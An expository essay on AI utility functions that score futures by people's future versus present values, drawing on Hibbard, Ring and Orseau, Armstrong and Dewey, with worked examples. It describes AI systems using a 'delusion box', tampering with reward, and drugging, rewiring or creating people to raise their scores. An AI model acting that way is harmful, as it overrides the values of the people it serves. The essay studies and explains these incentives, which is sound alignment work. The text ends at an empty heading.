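# Utility functions over hypothetical worlds and over the actual world: when a maximising AI gains by changing people

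## What does it mean to score hypothetical worlds rather than the actual one?

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible course of the world a number. A higher number means better by that rule. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how someone with consistent preferences chooses under uncertainty. AI researchers use them to specify what a machine should aim at. A maximising AI predicts the results of each available action and picks the one with the highest expected utility.

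Utility functions over hypothetical worlds and over the actual world differ mainly in whose values they use to score a possible future. The first kind uses the values of the people who would live in that future, so an AI can raise the score by improving their lives, but also by altering the people until they are easier to please. The second kind uses the values of people as they actually are, so altering them no longer helps in the same way. The terms are a little unfortunate, since every future an AI compares is hypothetical at the time.

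### Utility, expectation and candidate futures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to given ends. The theory uses a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible consequence of an action. The action's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its consequence.

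Take an invented case. Ruth lives in a fishing village and has an offer of work in a city, and an AI must accept or decline on her behalf. If she goes, there is a probability of 0.7 that the job lasts, and of 0.3 that the firm fails and she comes home within the year. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lasting job has utility 0.6 and the failed move 0.2. Staying in the village has utility 0.5, and the AI can treat that result as certain. The expected utility of moving is then

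$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48,$$

which is just below 0.5, so the AI declines the offer.

The usual justification for putting such numbers on a life is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) relies on it for its mathematical account of safe AI design. The theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. It sets four conditions: the preferences rank any two lotteries (completeness), they never run in a circle (transitivity), some mixture of a better and a worse lottery always matches one that lies between them (continuity), and mixing the same third lottery into both sides never reverses a preference (independence). The preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries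 in the same order. The theorem takes the preferences as given, so it applies equally to Ruth's preferences today and the ones she will have in five years, and it gives no reason to favour either set.

The probabilities come from a world model, the AI's means of predicting what will follow from what it does. In Hibbard's framework the AI, or agent, sends an action $a$ to its environment at each time step and receives an observation $o$. A history $h$ lists all the actions and observations so far, and the world model gives the probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$ of the next observation. The value of a history is

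$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_a v(ha), \qquad v(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao),$$

where $u$ is the utility function and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. Hibbard compares the calculation to chess: agent and environment move in turn, and the agent works through a branching tree of possible continuations before it makes its own move.

Each branch of that tree describes a candidate future, a possible course of the world that the AI predicts and scores before acting. The letter $w$ will stand for one. (Strictly speaking, a branch lists only actions and observations, and getting from those to a course of the world takes a further step, which turns out to matter.)

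### Every candidate future is hypothetical

When the AI decides for Ruth, none of the futures it compares has happened, and at most one will. Her next year in the village is as much a prediction as her next year in the city. If the AI could score only the actual world, it would have a single number and nothing to compare it with. So even a utility function "over the actual world" has to score hypothetical futures.

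There is a real puzzle about such hypotheticals. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, start from the usual picture of choice as maximising some function $f(a)$ of the action. That picture suits a player who sits outside a video game. An agent inside its environment may be able to predict its own behaviour, and if it is certain that it will not take action $A$, then $P(A) = 0$ and the probability of any result $B$ given $A$ comes out as

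$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent that reasons by formal proof and takes a five-dollar bill when it could have had ten. The agent proves that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, and this conditional is true because the agent never takes the ten. They regard the general problem as open. It affects any system that compares actions by what their results would be, regardless of whose values it uses to score them, so it gives no reason to prefer one source of values to another.

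"Hypothetical versus actual" can mean at least three other things, which are easy to confuse. The first is whose values are used to score a future, those of the people in it or those of people who actually exist. The second is what the AI's utility function depends on, which might be the outside world, the AI's observations, or a simulation. The third is what defines the values, which could be something real, such as the choices people make, or something imagined, such as what people would say after long reflection in a situation that need never occur.

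Designers can answer each of these questions separately. An AI might track the outside world accurately and still score Ruth's city life by the values she would have as a city-dweller. From here on, the main subject is whose values the AI uses to score a world.

### The moving and the fixed evaluator

The evaluator $j$ is the person whose values are used to score a candidate future $w$, or a model of that person. $V(w, j)$ is the score of $w$ under $j$'s values. This notation separates the future being judged from the evaluator, which a plain utility function $U(w)$ does not do.

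Write $j(w)$ for people as they would be in $w$, and $j_0$ for people as they actually are at some chosen reference time, for instance the moment of decision. There are then two rules an AI could follow:

- moving evaluator: $U(w) = V(w, j(w))$, so that people as they would be in each future score that future;
- fixed evaluator: $U(w) = V(w, j_0)$, so that people as they actually are at the reference time score every future.

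The utilities in Ruth's case were the ones she has today. She likes the salary and dislikes noise and crowds. Suppose the AI also predicts that after five years she would have come to like the city.

| Candidate future | Probability, given the action | Score by Ruth today, $V(w, j_0)$ | Score by Ruth in that future, $V(w, j(w))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves and the job lasts | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
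| She moves and the firm fails | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| She stays in the village | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the moving evaluator, the expected utility of the move is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$, and the AI accepts the job. The events and their probabilities are the same as before, but the utility of one outcome has changed because a different version of Ruth assigns it.

Both columns score hypothetical futures. With the fixed evaluator, only the person doing the scoring is actual. The example doesn't show that the fixed evaluator is right, since many people would advise Ruth to give some weight to the woman who will be living that life. But the 0.9 depends partly on the city and partly on what Ruth becomes, and an AI may be able to influence both. The first version of Hibbard's formula for human satisfaction has a moving evaluator.

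The same choice arises over an AI's own utility function, if that function can change. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* compares three idealised agents that know their utility functions will change. One scores the whole future by its present function, another scores each moment by the function it will have at that moment, and the third scores everything by its final function. Heinisch tests them on a bargain devised by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent gets maximal utility for ever in return for becoming a simpleton that always takes the same action. The agent that scores by its final function always accepts. The agent that scores moment by moment accepts if the later gain outweighs the loss as measured by its current function. The agent that scores by its present function places no value in itself on scoring highly under a future function. Heinisch also objects to this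 agent, because it plans for opportunities it will predictably pass up once its function has changed.

### The world, or observations of it

Suppose an AI's designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. The AI receives a camera image of the room, and a reward signal when a human observer presses a button. This example comes from *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on making AI systems do what people intend. The designers want something to happen in the room, but they train the AI through the image and the signal. Heinisch writes that if a man called Bob holds the button, a clever enough system could further Bob's goals, but it could also threaten him, deceive him, or get someone more pliable to take his place.

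*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalises the gap between the world and what an agent observes. It splits the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a "delusion box" through which every observation passes before reaching the agent. Each action has two parts, a move in the inner environment and a program $d$ for the box. When the inner environment produces an observation $o_e$, the agent receives $d(o_e)$. At first $d$ changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it at any step and so give itself any observation.

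For an agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1, where the reward arrives as part of the observation, the argument takes only a few lines. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to there being a delusion box, and $\bar r < 1$ the reward it expects on average if it leaves the box alone. By programming the box to show a constant reward of 1, it can expect at least $p$. By leaving the box alone, it can expect at most

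$$p\,\bar r + (1-p)\times 1 = 1 - p\,(1-\bar r),$$

and even this is generous, since it assumes full reward in every world that has no box. Using the box is better as soon as $p > 1/(2-\bar r)$. For an agent that earns 0.5 honestly, the threshold is two-thirds. It stays below 1 whenever honest work earns less than the maximum, and exploration can bring $p$ as near to 1 as necessary.

Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent seeking a goal defined by its observations would also use the box constantly, as would one seeking to predict its observations correctly, since the box can supply a very predictable stream. Of the four kinds of agent they consider, only one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn little from a program it wrote itself. They offer arguments rather than full proofs. Hibbard compares the result with experiments from the 1950s, the source of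 the term "wireheading", in which rats pressed a lever to send current into the reward centres of their own brains and neglected to eat.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) introduces its remedy with the example of Hibbard's dogs. He cannot see or hear them, and concludes that they are resting in the kitchen, reasonably happy. He judges how they are doing from his mental model of the house, which his observations inform but do not replace. Because he cares about the dogs, he has reason to avoid a delusion that would spoil this model and leave him less able to look after them. Films do not confuse him, because what he sees on the screen goes into a separate model of a make-believe world, which plays a different part in his motives.

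For an AI, Hibbard turns this into two steps. The agent first infers from its history $h$ the most probable model of its environment,

$$q = \operatorname{argmax}_{q'} P(h \mid q')\,\rho(q'),$$

where $\rho(q')$ favours shorter models. It then computes utility from the states $z$ that the model attributes to the environment, weighting each by its probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

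Scoring a hypothetical world requires a further step, from a list of observations to a course of events in the world. Because the agent has to learn its model of the world, its designers cannot point to a part of that model in advance. They write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent must find something in the learned model that fits.

Hibbard tests the idea on two toy environments. In the first, three on/off variables follow a fixed cycle, which chance disturbs with probability 0.01 at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and earns utility by matching the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, which amounts to a delusion box. It can infer the hidden variable about 99 per cent of the time if it leaves its observations unaltered, but only 50 per cent of the time if it overwrites them. In the second environment, the agent must predict a variable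 that holds its value for four steps and then takes a random one. With unaltered observations its long-run average is 0.875, because in every four steps it is certain to be right on three and has an even chance on the other. If it deludes itself, the average is 0.5. In both environments, the agent maximises utility by leaving its observations alone.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. The incentive to keep watching also depends on the world being partly random. In a fully deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing more by watching. An agent that "cares about the real world" also still scores a model of it. Hibbard would ideally compute utility from the actual environment, but no agent has direct access to that, and a model can be badly wrong. In his book, he imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

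Still, the approach deals with the failure that Ring and Orseau described, and Demski and Garrabrant credit a closely related proposal by Daniel Dewey with the same success. If an agent uses its current utility function to score the predicted results of each plan, a plan to tamper with that function scores badly, because the agent judges it by the untampered version. Such an agent would also gain nothing from a simulation full of contented villagers, provided that its utility function is about real villagers and its model distinguishes them from simulated ones.

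### People are part of the world

An accurate model of the world includes people. Hibbard lists human health, wealth and happiness among the things a designer's description might pick out, and these are features of the environment just as crop yields are. An AI can therefore change them in more than one way. Suppose its utility function measures how satisfied the real Ruth is with her life, not how often she smiles in camera images. The AI could find her a better job. If it had the means, it could also change her into someone whom any job would satisfy. She really would be satisfied, and the AI's model would correctly represent her as satisfied, so there would be no delusion for a model-based utility function to prevent.

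Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking it. An agent might correctly locate value in human beings rather than in the reward button and still have a reason to give people the drug, because drugged people are much easier to satisfy. Better observation wouldn't prevent this, since an agent that models human psychology more accurately can better predict which changes would work.

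A guarantee that the AI will keep its own utility function does not help either. Hibbard proves that an agent will not choose to rewrite its utility function if the discount is constant, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. But if that function is Ruth's satisfaction as she would then report it, the AI can score higher by changing Ruth without rewriting the function.

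In his later book, Hibbard illustrates the case for model-based utility functions with a drawing of a man who holds a syringe and pictures his life as an addict. The man cares about his health, family, friends and work, foresees that he would neglect them all, and puts the syringe away. Hibbard compares him to an agent that refuses to blind itself. I think the example also illustrates something else, and the difference matters for AI.

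The man needs an accurate picture of the addict's life, but he refuses the drug because he scores that life by what he cares about now. If he had the same picture but scored it by the addict's values, he might well use the syringe.

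## Why does scoring a future by its own people's satisfaction reward changing them?

A designer can build the addict's way of scoring into an AI without meaning to. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) proposed that an AI should judge each possible future by how satisfied people would be with it. Hibbard noticed that this gave the AI a reason to alter the people, and he replaced the formula in the paper's next paragraph. The discarded formula is a clear example of a moving evaluator, although nothing in it looks dangerous at first.

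### Hibbard's satisfaction formula

Hibbard wanted powerful AI to share human values, but he doubted that people could write their values down. His book describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed a man the photograph he had not chosen, and many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it. Translation programs that followed linguists' rules worked poorly, and programs that learned from large samples of real language did better, so Hibbard proposed that an AI should learn human values statistically too.

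Only a powerful AI can learn values well, but such an AI isn't safe until it has learned them, so Hibbard splits the job between two agents. The first only observes people, including their conversations with many simpler surrogate agents. From the resulting history, it infers the most probable model of its environment, as the agent in his earlier paper did. The second agent takes over the finished model and acts.

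The model includes models of people, and the second agent can talk to them in ordinary language. To score a possible future, it runs the model forward to that point and asks the modelled Ruth, say, to rate her recent experience from 0 to 1. (For a small child, the modelled parents answer.) The designers don't need to understand how the model produces her answer. Hibbard writes the rating as

$$u_d(z')(h_d(z')),$$

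which looks worse than it is:

- $d$ is a person on a list that the designers have drawn up, in this case Ruth.
- $z'$ is one sequence of states that the model could pass through on its way to some future moment. It corresponds to the candidate future $w$.
- $h_d(z')$ is the history of Ruth's dealings with the world around her, as they go in $z'$.
- $u_d(z')$ is Ruth's utility function as it stands at the end of $z'$.

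The whole expression is the score that Ruth, as she would be in that future, gives to her life there.

Because the model is partly random, the modelled Ruth may answer differently on different runs. Let $z''$ be a continuation of $z'$ in which the agent puts its question and she answers within the time limit, and let $s(z'')$ be her answer. Hibbard estimates the score by

$$u_d(z')(h_d(z')) = \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z')\, s(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z')}.$$

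Suppose Ruth answers 0.5 with probability 0.6, answers 0.9 with probability 0.2, and otherwise fails to answer in time. Her score is then $(0.30 + 0.18)/0.8 = 0.6$. The AI averages these scores over everyone on the list, then weights the average for each $z'$ by the probability of $z'$.

Here $z'$ determines both the life Ruth leads, through $h_d(z')$, and the values by which she judges that life, through $u_d(z')$. This is $V(w, j(w))$ in different notation.

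Hibbard concludes that the AI will be motivated to modify each person's utility function so that it is easier to maximise. He states this in one sentence, without proof, and compares it to Daniel Dewey's argument that agents trained by reward will change their surroundings to collect the reward without doing what their designers intended. A drawing in Hibbard's later book shows an AI that earns reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that the reward comes whether or not it helps him. Hibbard adds that his own first proposal had the same flaw. In 2001 he suggested training AI to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, which could lead it to alter people so that they showed more happiness.

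Saying that an agent is "motivated" to change people means only that some action that alters them will score higher than every action that leaves them as they are. Simple arithmetic is enough to check this in a particular case. The agent needs no wish to control anyone, because in Hibbard's framework it has no drives beyond its utility function.

### The polluted river

Suppose a tannery upstream of Ruth's village has polluted the river, which an AI manages. The AI can do nothing, clean the river, or leave it dirty and drug the villagers so that they like it that way. For simplicity, assume the villagers all agree with each other.

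| What the AI does | Score by the villagers as they are now, $V(w, j_0)$ | Score by the villagers in that future, $V(w, j(w))$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cleans the river | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alters the villagers | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The present villagers rate the altered future below doing nothing, because the river would be just as dirty and they would hate to have their tastes rewritten. But altering them scores highest of the three actions in the right-hand column, which is the one an AI with a moving evaluator uses.

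It helps to separate the two things that can raise a score in that column. Let $w$ be the future in which the AI does nothing and the villagers keep their present values, and let $w'$ be any other future. The AI's gain from choosing $w'$ is $V(w', j(w')) - V(w, j_0)$. Adding and subtracting $V(w', j_0)$, the score that the present villagers would give to $w'$, splits the gain in two:

$$V(w', j(w')) - V(w, j_0) = \big[V(w', j_0) - V(w, j_0)\big] + \big[V(w', j(w')) - V(w', j_0)\big].$$

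The first bracket is the improvement according to present values, with the same people scoring both futures. The second bracket holds the future constant and changes who scores it, so it is the gain from changing the evaluator.

If the AI cleans the river, the gain is $0.4 = 0.4 + 0$, all of it improvement. If the AI alters the villagers, the gain is

$$0.59 = -0.3 + 0.89.$$

The villagers lose 0.3 by their present values, but the AI more than offsets this by replacing them with people who score the same future 0.89 higher. It computes only the total, so which bracket a gain comes from makes no difference to its choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI alignment in general, arguing that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that shape what people come to want.

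A positive second bracket isn't always sinister. When Ruth moved to the city and came to like it, her score for the lasting job rose from 0.6 to 0.9, and most people would call that settling in. The villagers might likewise take up swimming in the clean river and come to value it more than they do now. But a moving evaluator credits the AI equally for a taste that grew out of a better life and for one that it produced with a drug. (Whether the drugged villagers are really better off is a question about what is good for people, and the arithmetic doesn't answer it.)

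Some changes to people also show up in the first bracket. In *Rationalising humans*, Stuart Armstrong considers an AI that leaves a person's values as they are but rewires the person to pursue them more effectively. The AI gains by doing this whenever it can, unless the person is already perfectly rational. It might turn the villagers into tireless campaigners for a clean river. Armstrong sees no harm in this if the AI has a complete account of their values. But people also care about their identity and about not being coerced, and he finds it hard to see how to write those values down.

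### When changing people pays

The altered villagers' 0.99 assumes that the drug works. Suppose it works with probability $p$, and that otherwise the villagers keep their values and score the result at 0.1, since the river is still dirty and they now know what the AI attempted. Altering them beats cleaning the river if

$$0.99\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) > 0.8,$$

which means $p$ above about 0.79. An AI with crude means of influence would clean the river. If the pollution were so bad that cleaning could raise the score only to 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.45, and a much less reliable drug would do. So the incentive to change people is strongest where the means of change are cheap and reliable, and where people's existing values are hard to serve.

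The incentive to change people disappears if the AI has no means of changing them, or if it can already satisfy them almost completely. On a scale that ends at 1, changing people can add at most the difference between 1 and the best score available without changing them. If cleaning the river scored 0.995, the drug would score lower.

Speed also matters, because Hibbard's agent adds up utility over time and discounts it by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Suppose cleaning the river takes ten years, with a utility of 0.4 a year until it is done and 0.8 a year forever after, while a weaker drug takes one year and raises utility only to 0.7. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per year, the discounted total is about 5.4 for cleaning and 6.7 for the drug. The AI would choose the drug, even though its final score is lower, because the benefit comes sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the totals are about 76 and 70, so the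 AI would choose cleaning. Hibbard recommends a $\gamma$ close to 1 so that the AI takes long-term consequences into account, and here that would also stop it from choosing the weaker drug. It would still choose the original drug, which has a total of about 98.

Values can also be hard to serve because people disagree. Suppose that ten of a hundred villagers work at the tannery and score the clean river at 0.35, while the other ninety score it at 0.85, so the average is still 0.8. The AI could clean the river and then alter only the ten tannery workers. If they came to score the result at 0.99, the average would rise to 0.864. Hibbard's repaired formula gives extra weight to raising low scores, so that the AI helps those who need it most. If a designer combined that weighting with a moving evaluator, it would lead the AI to alter the least satisfied people first.

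An AI can change people's preferences without drugs or surgery. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people online, can acquire an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Recommendations are much weaker than a drug that rewrites tastes, but they are easy to make, and the system can repeat them many times.

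### Creating people who are easy to please

An AI can also raise an average without altering anyone. Suppose the formula averages over whoever is alive in the future that the AI is scoring. A hundred villagers live beside the clean river and score their lives at 0.8. The AI then brings nine hundred new people into existence, designed to be content with almost anything, who score their lives at 0.99. The average becomes

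$$\frac{100 \times 0.8 + 900 \times 0.99}{1000} = 0.971.$$

The original villagers might even end up worse off. If the crowding lowered their satisfaction to 0.5, the average would still be 0.941, well above the 0.8 they had when they were alone.

The two brackets can't measure this gain person by person, because the newcomers have no present values from which to compute $V(w', j_0)$. The gain comes from adding evaluators to the average, whereas the drug worked by changing the existing ones. Hibbard avoids the problem by averaging only over a fixed list of the people who exist when he switches on the second agent.

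A fixed list of people needs a rule for those who die. Hibbard points out that dropping the dead from the list when scoring a future, though a natural choice, could lead the AI to choose actions that cause the deaths of people with low scores. Suppose ninety villagers score their lives at 0.8 and ten miserable ones score theirs at 0.1, for an average of 0.73. If the ten died and the AI dropped them, the average would rise to 0.8. Hibbard instead keeps the dead on the list and scores them at 0, so the same ten deaths would lower the average to 0.72.

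### Engineered fanatics and yes-men

So far, the river AI has been able to change people in only one way. If it could choose people's values freely, it would look for the ones it could satisfy best. Armstrong considers this case in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, where he assumes that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give people almost any values.

He imagines an AI whose task is to satisfy human preferences, and observes that such a task usually goes wrong by taking the form

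$$R = \sum_{u \in U} I_u\, u.$$

$U$ is a set of utility functions that a person might have, and $I_u$ is 1 if the person agrees to maximise $u$ and 0 if not. If the AI can't influence the person, this setup looks harmless, since the person agrees to the $u$ that matches their actual values and the AI maximises it. If the AI can influence the person, it has an incentive to get them to agree to whichever $u$ is easiest to score highly on. Armstrong calls the result an engineered fanatic.

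He then looks for a way to detect when an AI is doing this. Suppose someone multiplies one of the functions in $U$ by a positive number, or adds a constant to it. If the villagers certainly want a clean river and the AI can't change that, its choice stays the same, because the best action by $u$ is also the best action by $1.5u$. But if the AI can choose what they want, rescaling may change its choice. In the river example, the AI can reach 0.8 by satisfying the taste for a clean river and 0.99 by instilling the taste for a dirty one. Multiplying every score under the clean-river taste by 1.5 raises the 0.8 to 1.2. The AI now leaves the villagers' tastes alone and cleans the river, although the rescaling didn't change what any villager wants.

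One possible test is whether the values people end up with depend heavily on how someone scaled the utility functions. If they do, the AI is probably choosing people's values for them; otherwise, it may be learning those values rather than changing them.

Armstrong shows why the test fails. Instead of making a fanatic, the AI could make a yes-man, a person who agrees to anything the AI suggests. The yes-man would agree whether the AI suggested the clean river under one scaling or the dirty one under another, so the AI has a reason to make the same kind of person under a wide range of scalings. The outcome looks stable, and the test passes an AI that has manipulated people more thoroughly than one that made fanatics. Hibbard's formula has the same flaw, since a person who answers 1 to every question would give the AI a perfect score whatever the state of the river.

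### The lack of a common scale

Using the factor of 1.5 is legitimate because a person's preferences don't fix the scale of the utility function. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example with three possible states of the world. One utility function assigns them 0, 1 and 3, and another assigns them −1, 1 and 5. The second is twice the first, minus 1, so both express the same preferences, including preferences among gambles.

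If a single person does the scoring, the first bracket is the difference between two of that person's scores, so a change of scale can alter its size but never its sign. On any scale that represents their values, the present villagers score the dirty river higher without the drug than with it. The second bracket subtracts the present villagers' score from the altered villagers' score, and the two groups' preferences don't determine how to convert one scale to the other. The 0.89, and so the AI's decision to use the drug, therefore depends on a convention that someone has to supply.

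Hibbard limits everyone's answers to between 0 and 1. He concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's utilities, but argues that without some way of combining them, a powerful AI would serve a single dictator. He likens the limits to "one person, one vote". They are a reasonable way to share influence among people who already exist. But when each future is scored by the people in it, the limits must also settle how satisfied an altered Ruth must be to outweigh what the present Ruth would lose.

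The limits do have one real advantage. In *Pascal's mugging in reward learning*, a post from 2017, Armstrong considers an AI that is almost sure that a person's values before brain surgery are the ones that count. It leaves a small probability $\varepsilon$ that the values after surgery count instead. Let $\Omega$ be the highest expected value that the AI could reach if it were free to pick the person's values, and $V^*$ the highest it could reach with the person's original values. Roughly, the AI will operate if

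$$\varepsilon\,\Omega > V^*.$$

With $V^* = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this requires $\Omega$ to exceed 800. Whether it does depends entirely on which utility functions the designers allow and how they scale them. The discussion below the post gives "the human doesn't eat" as an example of a value that is easy to instil. If no score can exceed 1, $\varepsilon$ would have to be above 0.8, so a remote possibility can no longer justify surgery. But a moving evaluator always counts the later values, which amounts to setting $\varepsilon$ at 1, and such limits then give little protection.

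Armstrong also suggests dividing each utility function by the highest value that the AI could reach on it. In the river example, the maximum would then be $0.8/0.8 = 1$ for the clean-river taste and $0.99/0.99 = 1$ for the dirty-river taste, so the AI would gain nothing by changing the villagers' taste. He doubts that this will always work. If the designers fix the divisors at the start, the divisors go out of date. For example, if cleaning later became harder and could reach only 0.6, the maximum for the clean-river taste would fall to $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, and the AI would again gain by using the drug. If the AI keeps updating the divisors, its later choices may conflict with its earlier plans.

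*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for another convention, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread. In the river example, this convention changes both the AI's choice and the kind of person it would want to create. The table normalises each set of values by subtracting its mean score over the three futures and dividing by the standard deviation. The scores for the altered villagers are invented, like the rest of the example.

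| Values | Nothing | Cleaned river | Altered villagers | Best rescaled score available to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The villagers as they are | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.28, by cleaning |
| Altered to like a dirty river | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.71, by altering |
| Altered to like only the future the AI brings about | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.41, by altering |

Both alterations scored 0.99 on the original scale, so the AI had no reason to prefer either. If the utility functions are rescaled to have equal variances, an AI that could only instil a taste for dirty rivers would clean the river, but one that could make people fanatics, who care about one outcome and are indifferent among the rest, would do so. Armstrong worked on the general problem with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, and in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he admits that they found no clearly best method.

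*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) has a theorem about how badly things can go when rewards are on the wrong scale. It also describes a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 points to a child who wants to be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 point to a child who wants to be a doctor. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and so asks the mother. If asking the mother loses the child a point, whichever career the child ends up wanting, the child still asks her and gets 9 points instead of 1, although asking the father would have been better for both a would-be banker and a would-be doctor.

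Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can push the expected result in some direction by its own actions. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of the possible reward functions would lead the agent to choose a policy that is certain to be worse than another by every one of them. (The relabelling must turn mixtures of reward functions into the same mixtures of their replacements. Stretching one function's scale is a simple case.)

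The river AI can make the same mistake. Suppose the drug requires an ugly clinic on the bank, which takes 0.1 off everyone's score. The altered villagers score their future at 0.89, and the present villagers score it at 0. The altered villagers would score doing nothing at 0.99, since the river would be just as dirty but there would be no clinic. The present villagers score doing nothing at 0.4. The AI builds the clinic because 0.89 is more than the 0.8 it could get by cleaning the river, even though both the present and the altered villagers would prefer that it did nothing.

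## How does scoring every future by actual people's values remove that reason?

Hibbard's repair changes a single symbol. In the formula he discarded, the future $z'$ supplied both the life that a person $d$ leads and the values by which $d$ judges it. Hibbard keeps the life and takes the values from the present:

$$u_d(z')(h_d(z')) \;\longrightarrow\; u_d(z_0)(h_d(z')).$$

Here $z_0$ is a course of events that ends when the designers switch on the acting agent. Ruth as she is at that moment judges the life she would lead in $z'$. The rule has changed from $V(w, j(w))$ to $V(w, j_0)$, where the evaluator $j_0$ is fixed.

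### A present person explores the future

The new score is harder to compute because the present Ruth has not lived the life she is rating. Hibbard proposes running two copies of the model, one at the end of $z'$ and the other at the end of $z_0$. Software connects them so that the present Ruth can see, hear and briefly explore the future village. She then rates it from 0 to 1. The AI averages her possible answers as in the first formula, but the probabilities now start from the present Ruth.

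The AI can't be certain what the present Ruth is like, because it knows her only through $h_0$, the record of what happened before it was switched on. It averages the ratings of every version of her that fits the record, weighting each by its probability. If there is a 75 per cent chance that she would rate a future at 0.6 and a 25 per cent chance that she would rate it at 0.4, the AI scores that future at 0.55. The record was complete before the AI first acted, so its actions can't change those weights.

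Finally, the AI combines the ratings of everyone on the fixed list $D_0$:

$$u_0(h', z') = \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{d \in D_0} f\big(u_d(h_0)(h_d(z'))\big).$$

Hibbard's function $f$ always increases but flattens as it rises, so raising a low score counts for more than raising a high score by the same amount. He leaves the exact curve open, but $f(x) = \ln(1+x)$ is one example. The ninety villagers score the clean river at 0.85, and the ten tannery workers score it at 0.35. If the AI could also tax the villagers to compensate the workers, the scores would become 0.82 and 0.6. The plain average would fall slightly, from 0.80 to 0.798, but the average of $f$ would rise from 0.584 to 0.586, so Hibbard's agent would choose this compensation.

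### The river again

When the AI compared doing nothing, $w$, with some other future, $w'$, its gain had two parts: an improvement by present values, and a gain from changing the evaluator. With a fixed evaluator, $j(w')$ becomes $j_0$, and the second part is

$$V(w', j_0) - V(w', j_0) = 0.$$

This holds for every $w'$, no matter how clever the AI is or how effective its drugs are. Only the first part is left. It is 0.4 for cleaning the river and $-0.3$ for altering the villagers, so the AI cleans the river.

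Several of the earlier difficulties also go away. A more reliable drug no longer makes the plan more attractive, since the present villagers score the attempt at 0.1 whether it succeeds or fails. Creating nine hundred easily pleased newcomers does not raise the score, because they are not on the list. A yes-man who would answer 1 to every question does not help, since the AI never asks him. The AI won't build the clinic, because the present villagers would rather it did nothing.

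The choice of scale also matters less. The designers still need a convention for weighing one villager's scores against another's, but the AI can no longer exploit that convention by producing people whose scores get more weight.

All this follows from the definition of the rule, but it assumes that the AI really computes $V(w, j_0)$, which is a large assumption. The rule removes one particular reason for changing people, namely that changed people would give higher scores.

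### The same choice in an agent's own goals

Researchers had already met a version of this problem inside the agent. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in whatever way brings it the most reward. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that the method can define only agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. An alternative he considered is the observation-utility agent, which applies a utility function $U$ to the whole history $h'$ that it predicts will follow an action $a$:

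$$a^* = \operatorname{argmax}_a \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid ha)\, U(h').$$

A reward-maximising agent would use the predicted sum of its rewards in place of $U(h')$. The name "observation-utility" is slightly misleading, since the history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. Hibbard points out that the agents that used the delusion box to deceive themselves had utility functions defined on observations alone, so they could not account for having blinded themselves. A function that also depends on actions can assign different values to a good view of the room and a faked one.

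Abram Demski explains the difference with philosophers' distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Ruth lives by the river" uses Ruth's name, while "'Ruth' has four letters" mentions it. An observation-utility agent uses its utility function by applying it to a predicted future. A reward-maximising agent in effect mentions the function. It predicts the output of the device that computes reward, so it rates a plan to tamper with that device very highly.

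An agent can use a utility function that only mentions people's values. For example, an observation-utility agent might use the function "how far the villagers get what they then want", which only mentions the villagers' values, as whatever they will be at the time. Hibbard's repair applies the distinction between using and mentioning to people's values. The AI uses the villagers' present values to score each future, instead of the values it predicts they will have.

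### Three ways to plan for one's own alteration

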